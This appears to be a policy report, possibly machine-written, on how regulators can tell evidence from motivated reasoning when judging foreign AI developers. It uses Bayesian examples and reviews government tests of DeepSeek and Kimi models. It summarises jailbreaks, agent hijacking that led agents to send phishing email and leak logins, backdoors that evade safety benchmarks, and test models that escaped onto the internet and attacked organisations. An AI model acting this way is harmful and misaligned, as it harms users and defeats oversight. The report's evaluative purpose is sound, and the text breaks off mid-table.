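# Separating Evidence from Motivated Reasoning When Assessing a Rival Developer's Risk

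## What a regulator is asked to judge

Governments increasingly have to decide whether AI models built abroad are safe enough for their citizens, firms and agencies to use. The body that decides often belongs to a state whose companies compete with the foreign developer and whose politicians may welcome a bad verdict. In this report, a rival developer is one whose home state competes with the assessor's, or whose success would harm the assessor's side in some way. The assessor is whoever does the judging, whether a regulator, an agency, a committee or a laboratory. Every such case raises the questions of what the evidence shows about the developer and what the people weighing it stand to gain. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

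On 30 September 2025 the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models trailed American ones and were far more vulnerable to attack. In a statement included in the announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, said that "American AI dominates". He credited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had ordered the tests, and said DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

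Much of that weakness was poor performance. DeepSeek's models solved fewer software and hacking tasks and cost more to run than a comparable American model. That is a reason not to buy them, but being worse at hacking makes a model less dangerous, if anything. The danger has to come from the attack results or from something the tests did not measure. In a post on X, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, Lutnick moved directly from the benchmark scores to the risk of letting "our adversaries" control AI, though none of the 19 benchmarks measured who controls DeepSeek.

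### The claims inside the word "dangerous"

An official who calls a developer dangerous may mean any of seven things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it directly | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do harmful things | Scores on tasks such as writing working software attacks | Whether the maker lets the public use the ability |
| Its safeguards are weak | The share of harmful requests it complies with under attack | How much harm it could do by complying |
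| It contains concealed functions | Hidden code, or a trigger that reliably changes its behaviour | Whether anyone planted the function on purpose |
| Its maker is careless | Skipped tests, slow fixes, escapes from test environments | Whether the maker means harm |
| Its maker breaks rules | Proof of smuggled chips, stolen data or fraud | Whether the product is unsafe |
| Its state can compel it | Laws, ownership, past orders to companies | Whether the state would use the power |
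| Dependence on it can be exploited | Market share, cost of switching, past cut-offs | Whether anything is wrong with the model today |

The clearest distinction is between what a model can do and what its safeguards prevent. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, on cyberattack tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ability and safeguards as separate findings. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 averaged 17 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. To measure ability, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public versions keep on. That is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it does not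 show what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from the American models.

Testers probe safeguards with two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Agent hijacking uses instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. How much either matters depends on how the maker distributes the model. K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A model's refusal rate therefore does little to limit a determined attacker, and the risk depends almost entirely on what the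 model can do. The same is true of American open-weight models. A company that runs the model unaltered as an office assistant has more reason to worry about hijacking, because a hijacked agent harms its own user.

A backdoor is a hidden function that does harm under a particular condition. A model with a backdoor can still pass the leading safety benchmarks because only a very specific input triggers it, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. The writer also warns about Chinese base models, citing a count by the security firm Protect AI of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. But that count covers the whole site, regardless of who uploaded the files. It is a good reason to scan every download, but it provides little evidence about whether Chinese developers plant backdoors.

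Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, belongs under rule-breaking. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Moonshot denied it, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timeline made it unlikely, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). If the accusation were true, Anthropic would have a grievance, and perhaps a case before the US International Trade Commission, but a bank already running K3 would be no less safe. A firm that breaks one rule may break another, so the accusation bears a little on Moonshot's character, but it is weak evidence about K3 itself.

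Questions of state power and dependence are about governments more than models, and not only about China. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggested that Beijing may itself fear relying on foreign technology that others could cut off in a crisis. Events in Washington soon gave that fear some support. Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the Trump administration had forced the company to switch off a powerful new model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the episode as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Foreign customers lost access whether or not they had found a flaw in the model.

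Advocates often run these claims together. Daniel Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, moves within one paragraph from weak safeguards to chip smuggling, distillation, use by the Chinese military and the displacement of American open-source developers. Every item may be true, but weak safeguards are not evidence of smuggling, and displacement harms competitors without affecting whether the model is safe to use. An August 2025 letter to Lutnick from Senator Young's office raises security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, then turns to officials' belief that the company helps China's military. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise lists the lack of a competitive American open-weight model among its findings on Chinese AI, and opens its recommendations with "Build the American Alternative".

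### Assessment, management and motive

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management means deciding what to do about it. Remler and the Just Security article both call for governments to test Chinese models, and both treat weak safeguards as a serious concern. The article proposes admitting any model that passes, wherever it comes from, while Remler also wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". A government may openly favour its own industry when it manages a risk, and voters can argue about that choice, but the preference should not affect its estimate of how likely the harm is.

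An improper motive usually affects a regulator's judgment through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants, often without noticing. This differs from lying, because an honest tester can do it by rechecking every surprising result and accepting every welcome one unchecked. Two motives matter most here. A protectionist motive is the wish to shield home firms from foreign competition. A partisan motive is the wish to help a party or government, or to punish its critics, and it can bias a regulator against a home developer as easily as a foreign one.

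### Where motive enters

Someone has to choose what a test will look for before it runs. According to NIST's own summary, the Action Plan directs CAISI to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but to look for security vulnerabilities and malign influence in the adversaries' systems. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee, quotes the plan's order to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A test designed for that purpose can detect Beijing's influence but no one else's. Its results may still be accurate, and CAISI did run American models through its DeepSeek tests for comparison, which partly corrects the imbalance. CAISI also serves as American industry's main point of contact with the government, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*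 described it as "pro-innovation" when Lutnick created it out of the US AI Safety Institute.

Motive also affects how people weigh the answer. In September 2025 Lutnick treated a trailing Chinese model as a vindication of the administration's AI policy. In July 2026 K3 beat American systems on several benchmarks, and David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, treated that as a reason to keep regulation light, as reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Their positions may be consistent, since a country can reasonably want the same policy to keep a lead and to defend a threatened one. But if a policy's supporters would have cited either result in its favour, the result doesn't support their argument. Khanna, from the other party, cited the K3 safeguard findings to argue that CAISI's lack of a permanent director was dangerous while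 Chinese models were advancing so fast.

Publication is the least visible of the three entry points. Suppose an agency tests ten home models and ten foreign ones, finds serious flaws in four of each, and releases only the foreign reports. Those reports would be accurate but would mislead readers about how the two groups compare. The American record is less clear. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Yet in July CAISI published its K3 results and a fairly complimentary assessment in which it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026). Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on propaganda and censorship.

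By November the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials might mute findings to please the American technology industry, which would bias the record in favour of American firms even if no one altered the tests of Chinese models. The agency is not entirely silent, since NIST is seeking comments on its draft guidance for evaluating AI. Even some who want it to publish give a competitive reason. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models as part of the fight to maintain "American leadership in AI".

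### Why a bad motive does not make a finding false

Whether a model obeys malicious requests doesn't depend on the assessor's motives or on whether a minister welcomes the finding. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the jailbreak results, including DeepSeek's supporters, can download the model and test it.

Self-interest is also too common to refute a claim. Jensen Huang headed Nvidia, which sells much of the world its AI chips, when he called for using excellent open-source models. Anthropic wants action against distillation by Chinese companies, and it competes with those companies. If a stake in the answer made testimony worthless, a regulator would have to discard the reassuring testimony as well as the alarming testimony.

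A motive reduces the weight of evidence that outsiders cannot check, such as a private benchmark, an unexplained choice of comparison model or an anonymous official's belief. The size of the reduction depends on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Agreement from another laboratory can restore some of the lost weight. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on narrow tasks but placed the model lower on longer simulated attacks. Britain is a US ally and therefore not neutral, but UK AISI did not get its results from the US government.

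An official can also be right that a model is easy to jailbreak and still want a ban to protect domestic companies. A sign of this is a remedy more severe than the finding justifies. For example, weak refusals might justify a warning or extra filters, but the official proposes excluding the company from the market.

### The same-standard check

The same-standard check tests whether an assessor would judge a finding the same way if it were about a domestic developer. The assessor writes down the finding without naming the company or its country, then looks for a domestic company with a similar result.

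Khanna's letter cites K3's escape from a test environment onto the open internet in the summer of 2026 as a security concern. Around the same time, according to the Just Security article, an OpenAI model under test got past its controls and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Neither company noticed until days or weeks later. An assessor who reads K3's escape as proof that Moonshot is dangerous has to reach a similar view of OpenAI and Anthropic, or name a difference that matters. One possible difference, in Moonshot's favour, is that K3 escaped during a third party's tests, so the faulty container may not have been Moonshot's. Another, which counts against the company, is that it has released K3's weights and cannot recall them.

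Passing the check does not require an assessor to treat every company alike. The Just Security article concludes that a safety regime good enough for domestic models should be good enough for foreign ones, and it calls the contrary view a "smokescreen for protectionism". That seems right for anything a laboratory can measure. But benchmarks can't measure Beijing's hold over Moonshot, because a model scores the same regardless of who can give orders to its maker. An assessor may therefore restrict one of two equally safe models if there is evidence of state power over its maker and the assessor openly gives that as the reason, rather than citing the jailbreak results.

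Chinese officials face the same problem with American models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that they have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States watch what users do. Most American readers would want to see the flaws demonstrated before believing this, and they can ask for the same kind of evidence for Washington's claims about DeepSeek.

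## How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

A flaw that anyone can reproduce is better evidence than an official's word, and probability theory offers a way to say how much better. An assessor begins with a prior, the probability she gives to a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. She then works out the likelihood ratio by dividing the chance of the evidence if the claim is true by its chance if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, takes a simple form when it uses odds:

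odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

In symbols, for evidence E and rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that the likelihood ratio alone determines the direction of the change. A ratio above 1 strengthens the belief, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however alarming the evidence sounds.

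### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an assessor sees a 5% chance that a rival developer is hiding harmful functions for its state, a 45% chance that it is careless, and a 50% chance that it is as careful as its competitors. Testers then find a very high jailbreak rate. Later, inspectors verify that the product contains a concealed function.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the jailbreak result | Belief after it | Chance of the concealed function | Belief after both |
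|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides harmful functions | 5% | 0.9 | 8% | 0.5 | 84% |
| Careless | 45% | 0.9 | 74% | 0.01 | 15% |
| As careful as competitors | 50% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.001 | under 1% |

The assessor first multiplies each prior by the chance of the jailbreak result under that hypothesis, which gives 0.045, 0.405 and 0.100. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55, gives revised beliefs of 8%, 74% and 18%. She then repeats the procedure for the concealed function, using these revised beliefs as her priors.

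The jailbreak result is good evidence that the developer is careless. It is almost no evidence of hidden functions, because a careless developer would produce the same result just as often as one that hides things. The odds of hiding to carelessness therefore stay at 1 to 9 after the test. The belief in hidden functions rises from 5% to 8% only because the careful explanation has become less probable. A careless developer might have left in an engineer's testing tool by mistake, but the concealed function is 50 times as probable from a developer that hides things, so the odds become 50 to 9.

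An assessor's opinion of Beijing or Washington enters through her prior, and people of good faith will have different priors. If she had started at 1% for hidden functions, with the other two explanations in the same proportion, she would have reached 2% after the jailbreak result and 51% after the concealed function. Starting at 20%, she would have reached 30% and then 96%. A trusting assessor and a suspicious one would be about as far apart after the jailbreak result as they were at the start, but both would take the charge seriously after the concealed function.

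Most people don't revise their beliefs in these proportions. Thaler (2021) found in experiments that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, though more experienced and more sophisticated participants made smaller errors. An assessor with the same tendency would read too much into the jailbreak rate and too little into the concealed function. Strong evidence can still overcome loyalty. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) used a national survey that was under way in Britain when a video unexpectedly came out from the Partygate scandal, which was about government gatherings during lockdown. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government lower afterwards. Onishi attributes this to clear evidence of severe misconduct and clear responsibility for it. Accusations against AI developers often lack one or the other.

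### Results that someone chose to publish

The likelihood ratio of a test result depends on how the result reached the assessor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe product fails any one test 5% of the time and a dangerous product fails it 80% of the time. A single failure then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which would take an assessor from even odds to 94% sure that the product is dangerous.

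Suppose a ministry runs 14 such tests and publishes only the worst result. The chance that a safe product passes all 14 is 0.95^14, or about 49%. So a safe product fails at least one test about 51% of the time, and a dangerous product does so almost every time. The likelihood ratio of the published failure is about 1 divided by 0.51, or roughly 2, and the same assessor should end up about 66% sure.

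The thirteen missing results could reverse the conclusion. If the product passed all of them, the full record would be very strong evidence that it is safe, because a product that fails 80% of its tests almost never passes 13 out of 14. This arithmetic assumes the tests are independent. A product would tend to pass or fail fourteen jailbreak tests together if they were built from similar prompts, so a single unlucky failure would be rarer and the published one somewhat more informative.

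To correct for selection, a reader must know how many tests the ministry ran. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek covered 19 benchmarks, so readers could see both wins and losses, but not whether other tests went unreported. Even readers who know about selection may not correct for it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that selective memory would do no harm if people corrected for what they tend to forget, but that substantial evidence suggests they don't.

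### Reports that share a source

Counting one finding several times has a similar effect. Suppose a security firm reports that a foreign model sends user data abroad, and an assessor gives the report a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her belief from 5% to about 14%. Four newspapers then carry the story. If all five reports were independent and equally good, she could multiply the ratios, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and her belief would rise to 93%. But if the newspapers only repeated the firm, they would have printed the same story whether the firm was right or wrong. Once she has counted the firm's report, each newspaper story has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should stay at 14%.

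Most real cases fall between these. A newspaper whose own engineer reproduced the data traffic adds nearly a full likelihood ratio of its own, and one that called two former employees adds less. When Khanna cited the findings on K3's safeguards, he added Democratic support but no new evidence. A joint report by two governments counts as two pieces of evidence only to the extent that each ran its own tests.

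Some verdicts carry no information even when they aren't copied from someone else. *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* argues that a motivated reasoner's disagreement should not change other people's minds, however able he is, because they know what he will conclude before he speaks. If a minister would call a foreign model dangerous whatever the laboratory found, that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. It doesn't change the likelihood ratio of the laboratory's results. If he unexpectedly declared the model safe, that would be considerable evidence that it was safe.

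### Claims that no result could weaken

After seeing the jailbreak result, the assessor believes there is an 8% chance that the developer planted hidden functions. This time the inspectors search the product and find nothing. In her table, inspectors have a 0.5 chance of finding a hidden function if the developer planted one, so the chance of a clean search in that case is also 0.5. The chance of a clean search is 0.99 if the developer is careless and 0.999 if it is careful. Her belief in hidden functions therefore falls to about 4%.

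That fall has to balance the rise that a find would have caused. Before the search, she thought the inspectors had about a 4.8% chance of finding something, which would have raised her belief to 84%. She thought a clean search was about 95.2% likely, and it lowered her belief to 4.3%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by how likely each result was, is 8.2%, where she started. The same balance holds for any evidence, so if one result of a test would strengthen a belief, the opposite result must weaken it, though perhaps only slightly. Most searches will miss a backdoor that responds to one rare input, so a clean search is weak evidence of innocence and never evidence of guilt.

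Officials have sometimes treated a lack of evidence as a sign of a threat. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) quotes an account by the psychologist Robyn Dawes of a congressional hearing in February 1942, when the United States was deciding what to do about Japanese Americans on the West Coast. A questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Earl Warren, whom the account describes as California's governor, replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and convinced him more than perhaps anything else that sabotage was coming. But the absence of sabotage was at least as probable if nobody was planning any as if a group was waiting for orders, so its likelihood ratio for a plot was at most 1, and probably a little lower. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands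 on red, black or green. No set of probabilities makes that consistent. An official who takes a clean scan of a Chinese model as proof that Beijing hides its backdoors well is reasoning as Warren did.

### The probability that justifies a ban

A regulator can have good reason to act on a danger it considers unlikely. Suppose a restriction costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is p, the restriction prevents an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth imposing when p is greater than C/L. If keeping a foreign model out of power-grid control rooms costs $10 million, and a hidden function there could cause $1 billion of damage, the threshold is 1%. An assessor who puts the probability of such a function at 2% can recommend the ban and still think the model is almost certainly harmless.

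The threshold is higher when a restriction is less effective. If operators can download the weights anyway and a ban prevents only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 4%, so a 2% probability no longer justifies the ban. A ban may not be the best choice even when the probability passes the threshold. At 2%, the expected loss is $20 million. A fully effective ban would prevent all of it for $10 million, a net gain of $10 million, while filters that cost $2 million and prevent 80% of the loss would have a net gain of $14 million.

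Motive can affect this calculation without changing the probability. A ban on a foreign model brings customers to domestic developers, and an official who decides that their gain matters but the extra cost to the control rooms does not will find that C is small, or even negative.

The honest course is to publish the 2%, even if officials fear it will sound weak. Saying instead that the model is probably compromised would mislead people with different costs and losses, such as a university for which a ban would make sense only above 30%. Officials would also find it hard to relax the ban after a search found nothing, because they would have to explain why a probable threat had become a remote one. And a home developer whose risk is also 2% would escape the same treatment, because nobody had announced the rival's real figure.

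The exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast shows how a precaution can be defended with false claims. A US commission later examined the policy in a report that the National Park Service has put online. Since the government had conceded that there was no evidence of sabotage, a core question for the commission was whether exclusion was justified as a precaution. General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, had also alleged that people on the coast were signalling to ships and sending radio messages to Japanese submarines. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*, inquiries with the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission showed that both allegations were untrue. John Burling, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote in April 1944 that DeWitt "in all probability did know" this. An honest case for precaution would have had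 to weigh a small and unsupported probability of sabotage against the harm of forcing families out of their homes.

### Is it irrational to discount unwelcome evidence?

Critics often accuse a regulator of a double standard when it looks for flaws in reports that clear a rival but accepts reports that condemn one. This may be bias, but it may also be sound reasoning. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) gives the example of a friend near Berkeley who is believable when she says she saw a coyote by her house, but not when she says she saw a polar bear. Likewise, an assessor with good reasons for a strong belief should doubt a report that contradicts it.

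Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, worked out how far that defence goes. Their example is a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, heard from a dozen co-workers and decided that he is doing badly, when one last co-worker calls him very capable. The last report is no less reliable than the others, but it is probably wrong. In their model, the supervisor's new estimate is

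new estimate = old estimate + (new report − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

where σ₀² is the uncertainty (the variance) of the old estimate and σ₁² that of the new report. Take an assessor who believes that 60% of attacks on a model succeed, give or take 5 points, and then sees a rough test that puts it at 20%, give or take 15 points. The fraction is 25/250, or one tenth, so she should move to 56%. She may fairly call the test unconvincing. She may not ignore it, and if she ends at 62% she has gone the wrong way.

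A well-known 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues seemed to show that evidence can move people's beliefs in the wrong direction. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't, and each side said that its view had hardened. Gerber and Green objected that the experimenters had asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring the views before and after. Other researchers who did measure them mostly found that the two sides did not move further apart. Gerber and Green also compared yearly changes in how Democrats and Republicans rated US presidents between 1953 and 1988, and found a correlation of 0.77. The two parties disagreed about presidents, but their ratings tended to rise and fall together.

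Jern and colleagues went further and showed that people with different background beliefs can rationally move apart on the same evidence. For example, two spectators glance at a chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is white and concludes the opposite. Jern and colleagues then applied the idea to the death penalty experiment. Suppose that when the experts' consensus is wrong, their bias makes a study as likely to come out wrong as right. Alice is 80% sure that the penalty deters, and equally sure that the experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% sure of the opposite on both points. After they read one study on each side, Alice's confidence that the penalty deters should rise to about 88% and Bob's should fall from 20% to about 12%, because each has a reason to blame the unwelcome study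 on bias.

An assessor who distrusts a laboratory, foreign or domestic, is justified in discounting its result only if she believed the laboratory was biased before seeing the result and would also discount results she likes. The most useful example for AI comes from a 1991 study of nuclear power, which Jern and colleagues discuss. After reading about a real breakdown that the plant had safely contained, supporters became more sure that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more sure that it isn't. Someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable can treat the containment as evidence that the plant is safe, while someone who thinks a safe plant should have no breakdowns can treat the breakdown as evidence that it is unsafe. An assessor can take either view of an AI agent that escapes a test environment and is quickly caught, provided she takes the same view of American and foreign agents.

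Jern and colleagues tested their theory on 417 online participants, who had to diagnose an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results. The disease figures made it rational for some participants to become more certain of their first diagnosis and for others to become less certain. Among those who were also asked which test was probably right, 43% became more certain when that was the rational response, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who weren't asked, the most common response in the same situation was to become less certain. This is limited support for the theory. Participants had no reason to care about the imaginary disease, so the study shows that people's beliefs can diverge without a motive, but not that this happens among regulators.

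Dorst objects in *Rational Polarization* that these models cannot explain divergence that people can predict. A standard Bayesian's present belief must equal her best estimate of her future rational belief, the same requirement that ruled out Warren's argument. But *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* points out that people's beliefs often drift in predictable directions as they sort themselves into like-minded groups. Dorst thinks this drift can still be rational on a different account of rationality. A regulator can use the standard account as a check. If everyone in an agency knows before a round of testing that the agency will end up more worried about DeepSeek, it should either be more worried already or find out what is making its worry grow.

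Inferring a motive from how someone reads evidence is harder still. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common experimental designs. In one, people judge identical methods that reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they judge the same information endorsed by either a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs change what people have reason to expect as well as what they want to believe. The same problem makes the same-standard check less reliable for detecting motive. An assessor who treats a finding about Moonshot more harshly than the same finding about OpenAI may have a protectionist motive or different priors about the two developers, and the unequal treatment alone cannot show which. It is still a reason to ask her for those priors and the evidence behind them.

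*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves that, in one natural model of belief, anyone swayed by a wish to reach a conclusion has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with a different prior who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Comparing how partisans respond to evidence therefore cannot detect motivated reasoning. For the same reason, an official who shows that Bayes' rule could have produced her conclusion has not shown that she lacked a motive.

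In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto et al. (2019) defended their pooled analysis of bias experiments by arguing that they had chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation. That makes a Bayesian explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem. Participants gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether the source was reliable. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be true, an unbiased person should trust both equally. Participants tended to trust the message they would rather believe.

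Another approach is to assign the motive at random. Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, gave 4,506 Americans information for or against President Obama's health care law. Some first wrote about what they disliked in their own party, and others about why they preferred it to the other party. Some messages were civil and others insulting. In the calm condition, unwelcome information moved people's attitudes by 6 percentage points and welcome information by 4, close to what a simulated Bayesian would do. Where the writing task or the insults had stirred up hostility, unwelcome information moved them by only 3 points and welcome information by 7. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not regulators, but officials who describe a test as part of a contest with adversaries create something like the hostile condition.

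Little and Nunnari used the fact that a rational learner should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. In the worked example, an assessor who learns of the concealed function before the jailbreak result still ends at 84%. In one study, participants' views were the same whether they learned which party backed a ballot proposition before or after reading about it, so party labels alone did not seem to distort their reading. In a separate study, they assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Order can affect memory for other reasons, but the contrast between the two studies suggests that having a case to make distorts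 judgment more than belonging to a party does. A regulator can easily apply this by having its staff write down their estimate of a rival's risk before anyone tells them which decision the ministry means to defend.

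## Laboratory tests of Chinese models by the US and British governments

Outsiders can check laboratory tests more easily than most other evidence about a rival developer, because anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests. Since September 2025 CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). UK AISI, private laboratories and an American competitor have tested some of the same models. Their measurements mostly agree, but there is disagreement about which models the testers chose for comparison, which attacks they tried, and whether one can infer anything about the companies from the results.

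### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's first published test compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

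The jailbreak figures are more useful than the hijacking figure because they include the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know which. People have also repeated the ratio without its qualifications. CNAS (2026), a policy report on seven Chinese developers, stated that "DeepSeek-based agents" are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. CAISI had measured this in 2025, and DeepSeek had since released a new flagship model.

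*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's own service. Closed models normally reach customers behind their makers' filters, so part of the gap may come from those filters. CAISI's set-up matches what a company gets when it runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, but not what users of DeepSeek's app get. The best control would be gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, but NIST's summary gives only one pooled figure, 8%, for the American models.

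The models used for comparison also came from only two American companies. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, noted that CAISI had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that has produced misinformation and hateful language. The same article quotes CAISI's cautions that the results were preliminary, that its methods had known limitations, and that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model". Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" was therefore a claim that CAISI had explicitly declined to make.

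CAISI also compared the models' costs, which have nothing to do with safety. Across 13 benchmarks, it found that one American model was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1 at a similar level of performance. The American model was GPT-5-mini, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but CAISI's finding means it cost about 54% more.

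A separate test measures how much models echo Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American ones did. CAISI explained the scoring more fully in December 2025, when it published its test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers asked a model a fixed set of questions and calculated the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agreed with. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the question set by then, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's.

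K2 Thinking's scores are good evidence of bias in its Chinese answers but weak evidence of a campaign aimed at foreigners. A company trying to win over foreigners would have little reason to confine the party line to Chinese. A company obeying censorship rules at home, or training on Chinese text already shaped by censors, would produce roughly this pattern. Chinese speakers abroad would still get the slanted answers, though.

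### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap

CAISI's next test of DeepSeek addressed several of these objections. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

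The estimate uses item response theory, a method that psychologists devised for scoring exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI took results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted them. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

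V4 scored 800 on that scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted scores against release dates and fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The American line reaches any given score roughly eight months earlier.

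A single score assumes that every task measures the same underlying ability, and V4's results were very uneven:

| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
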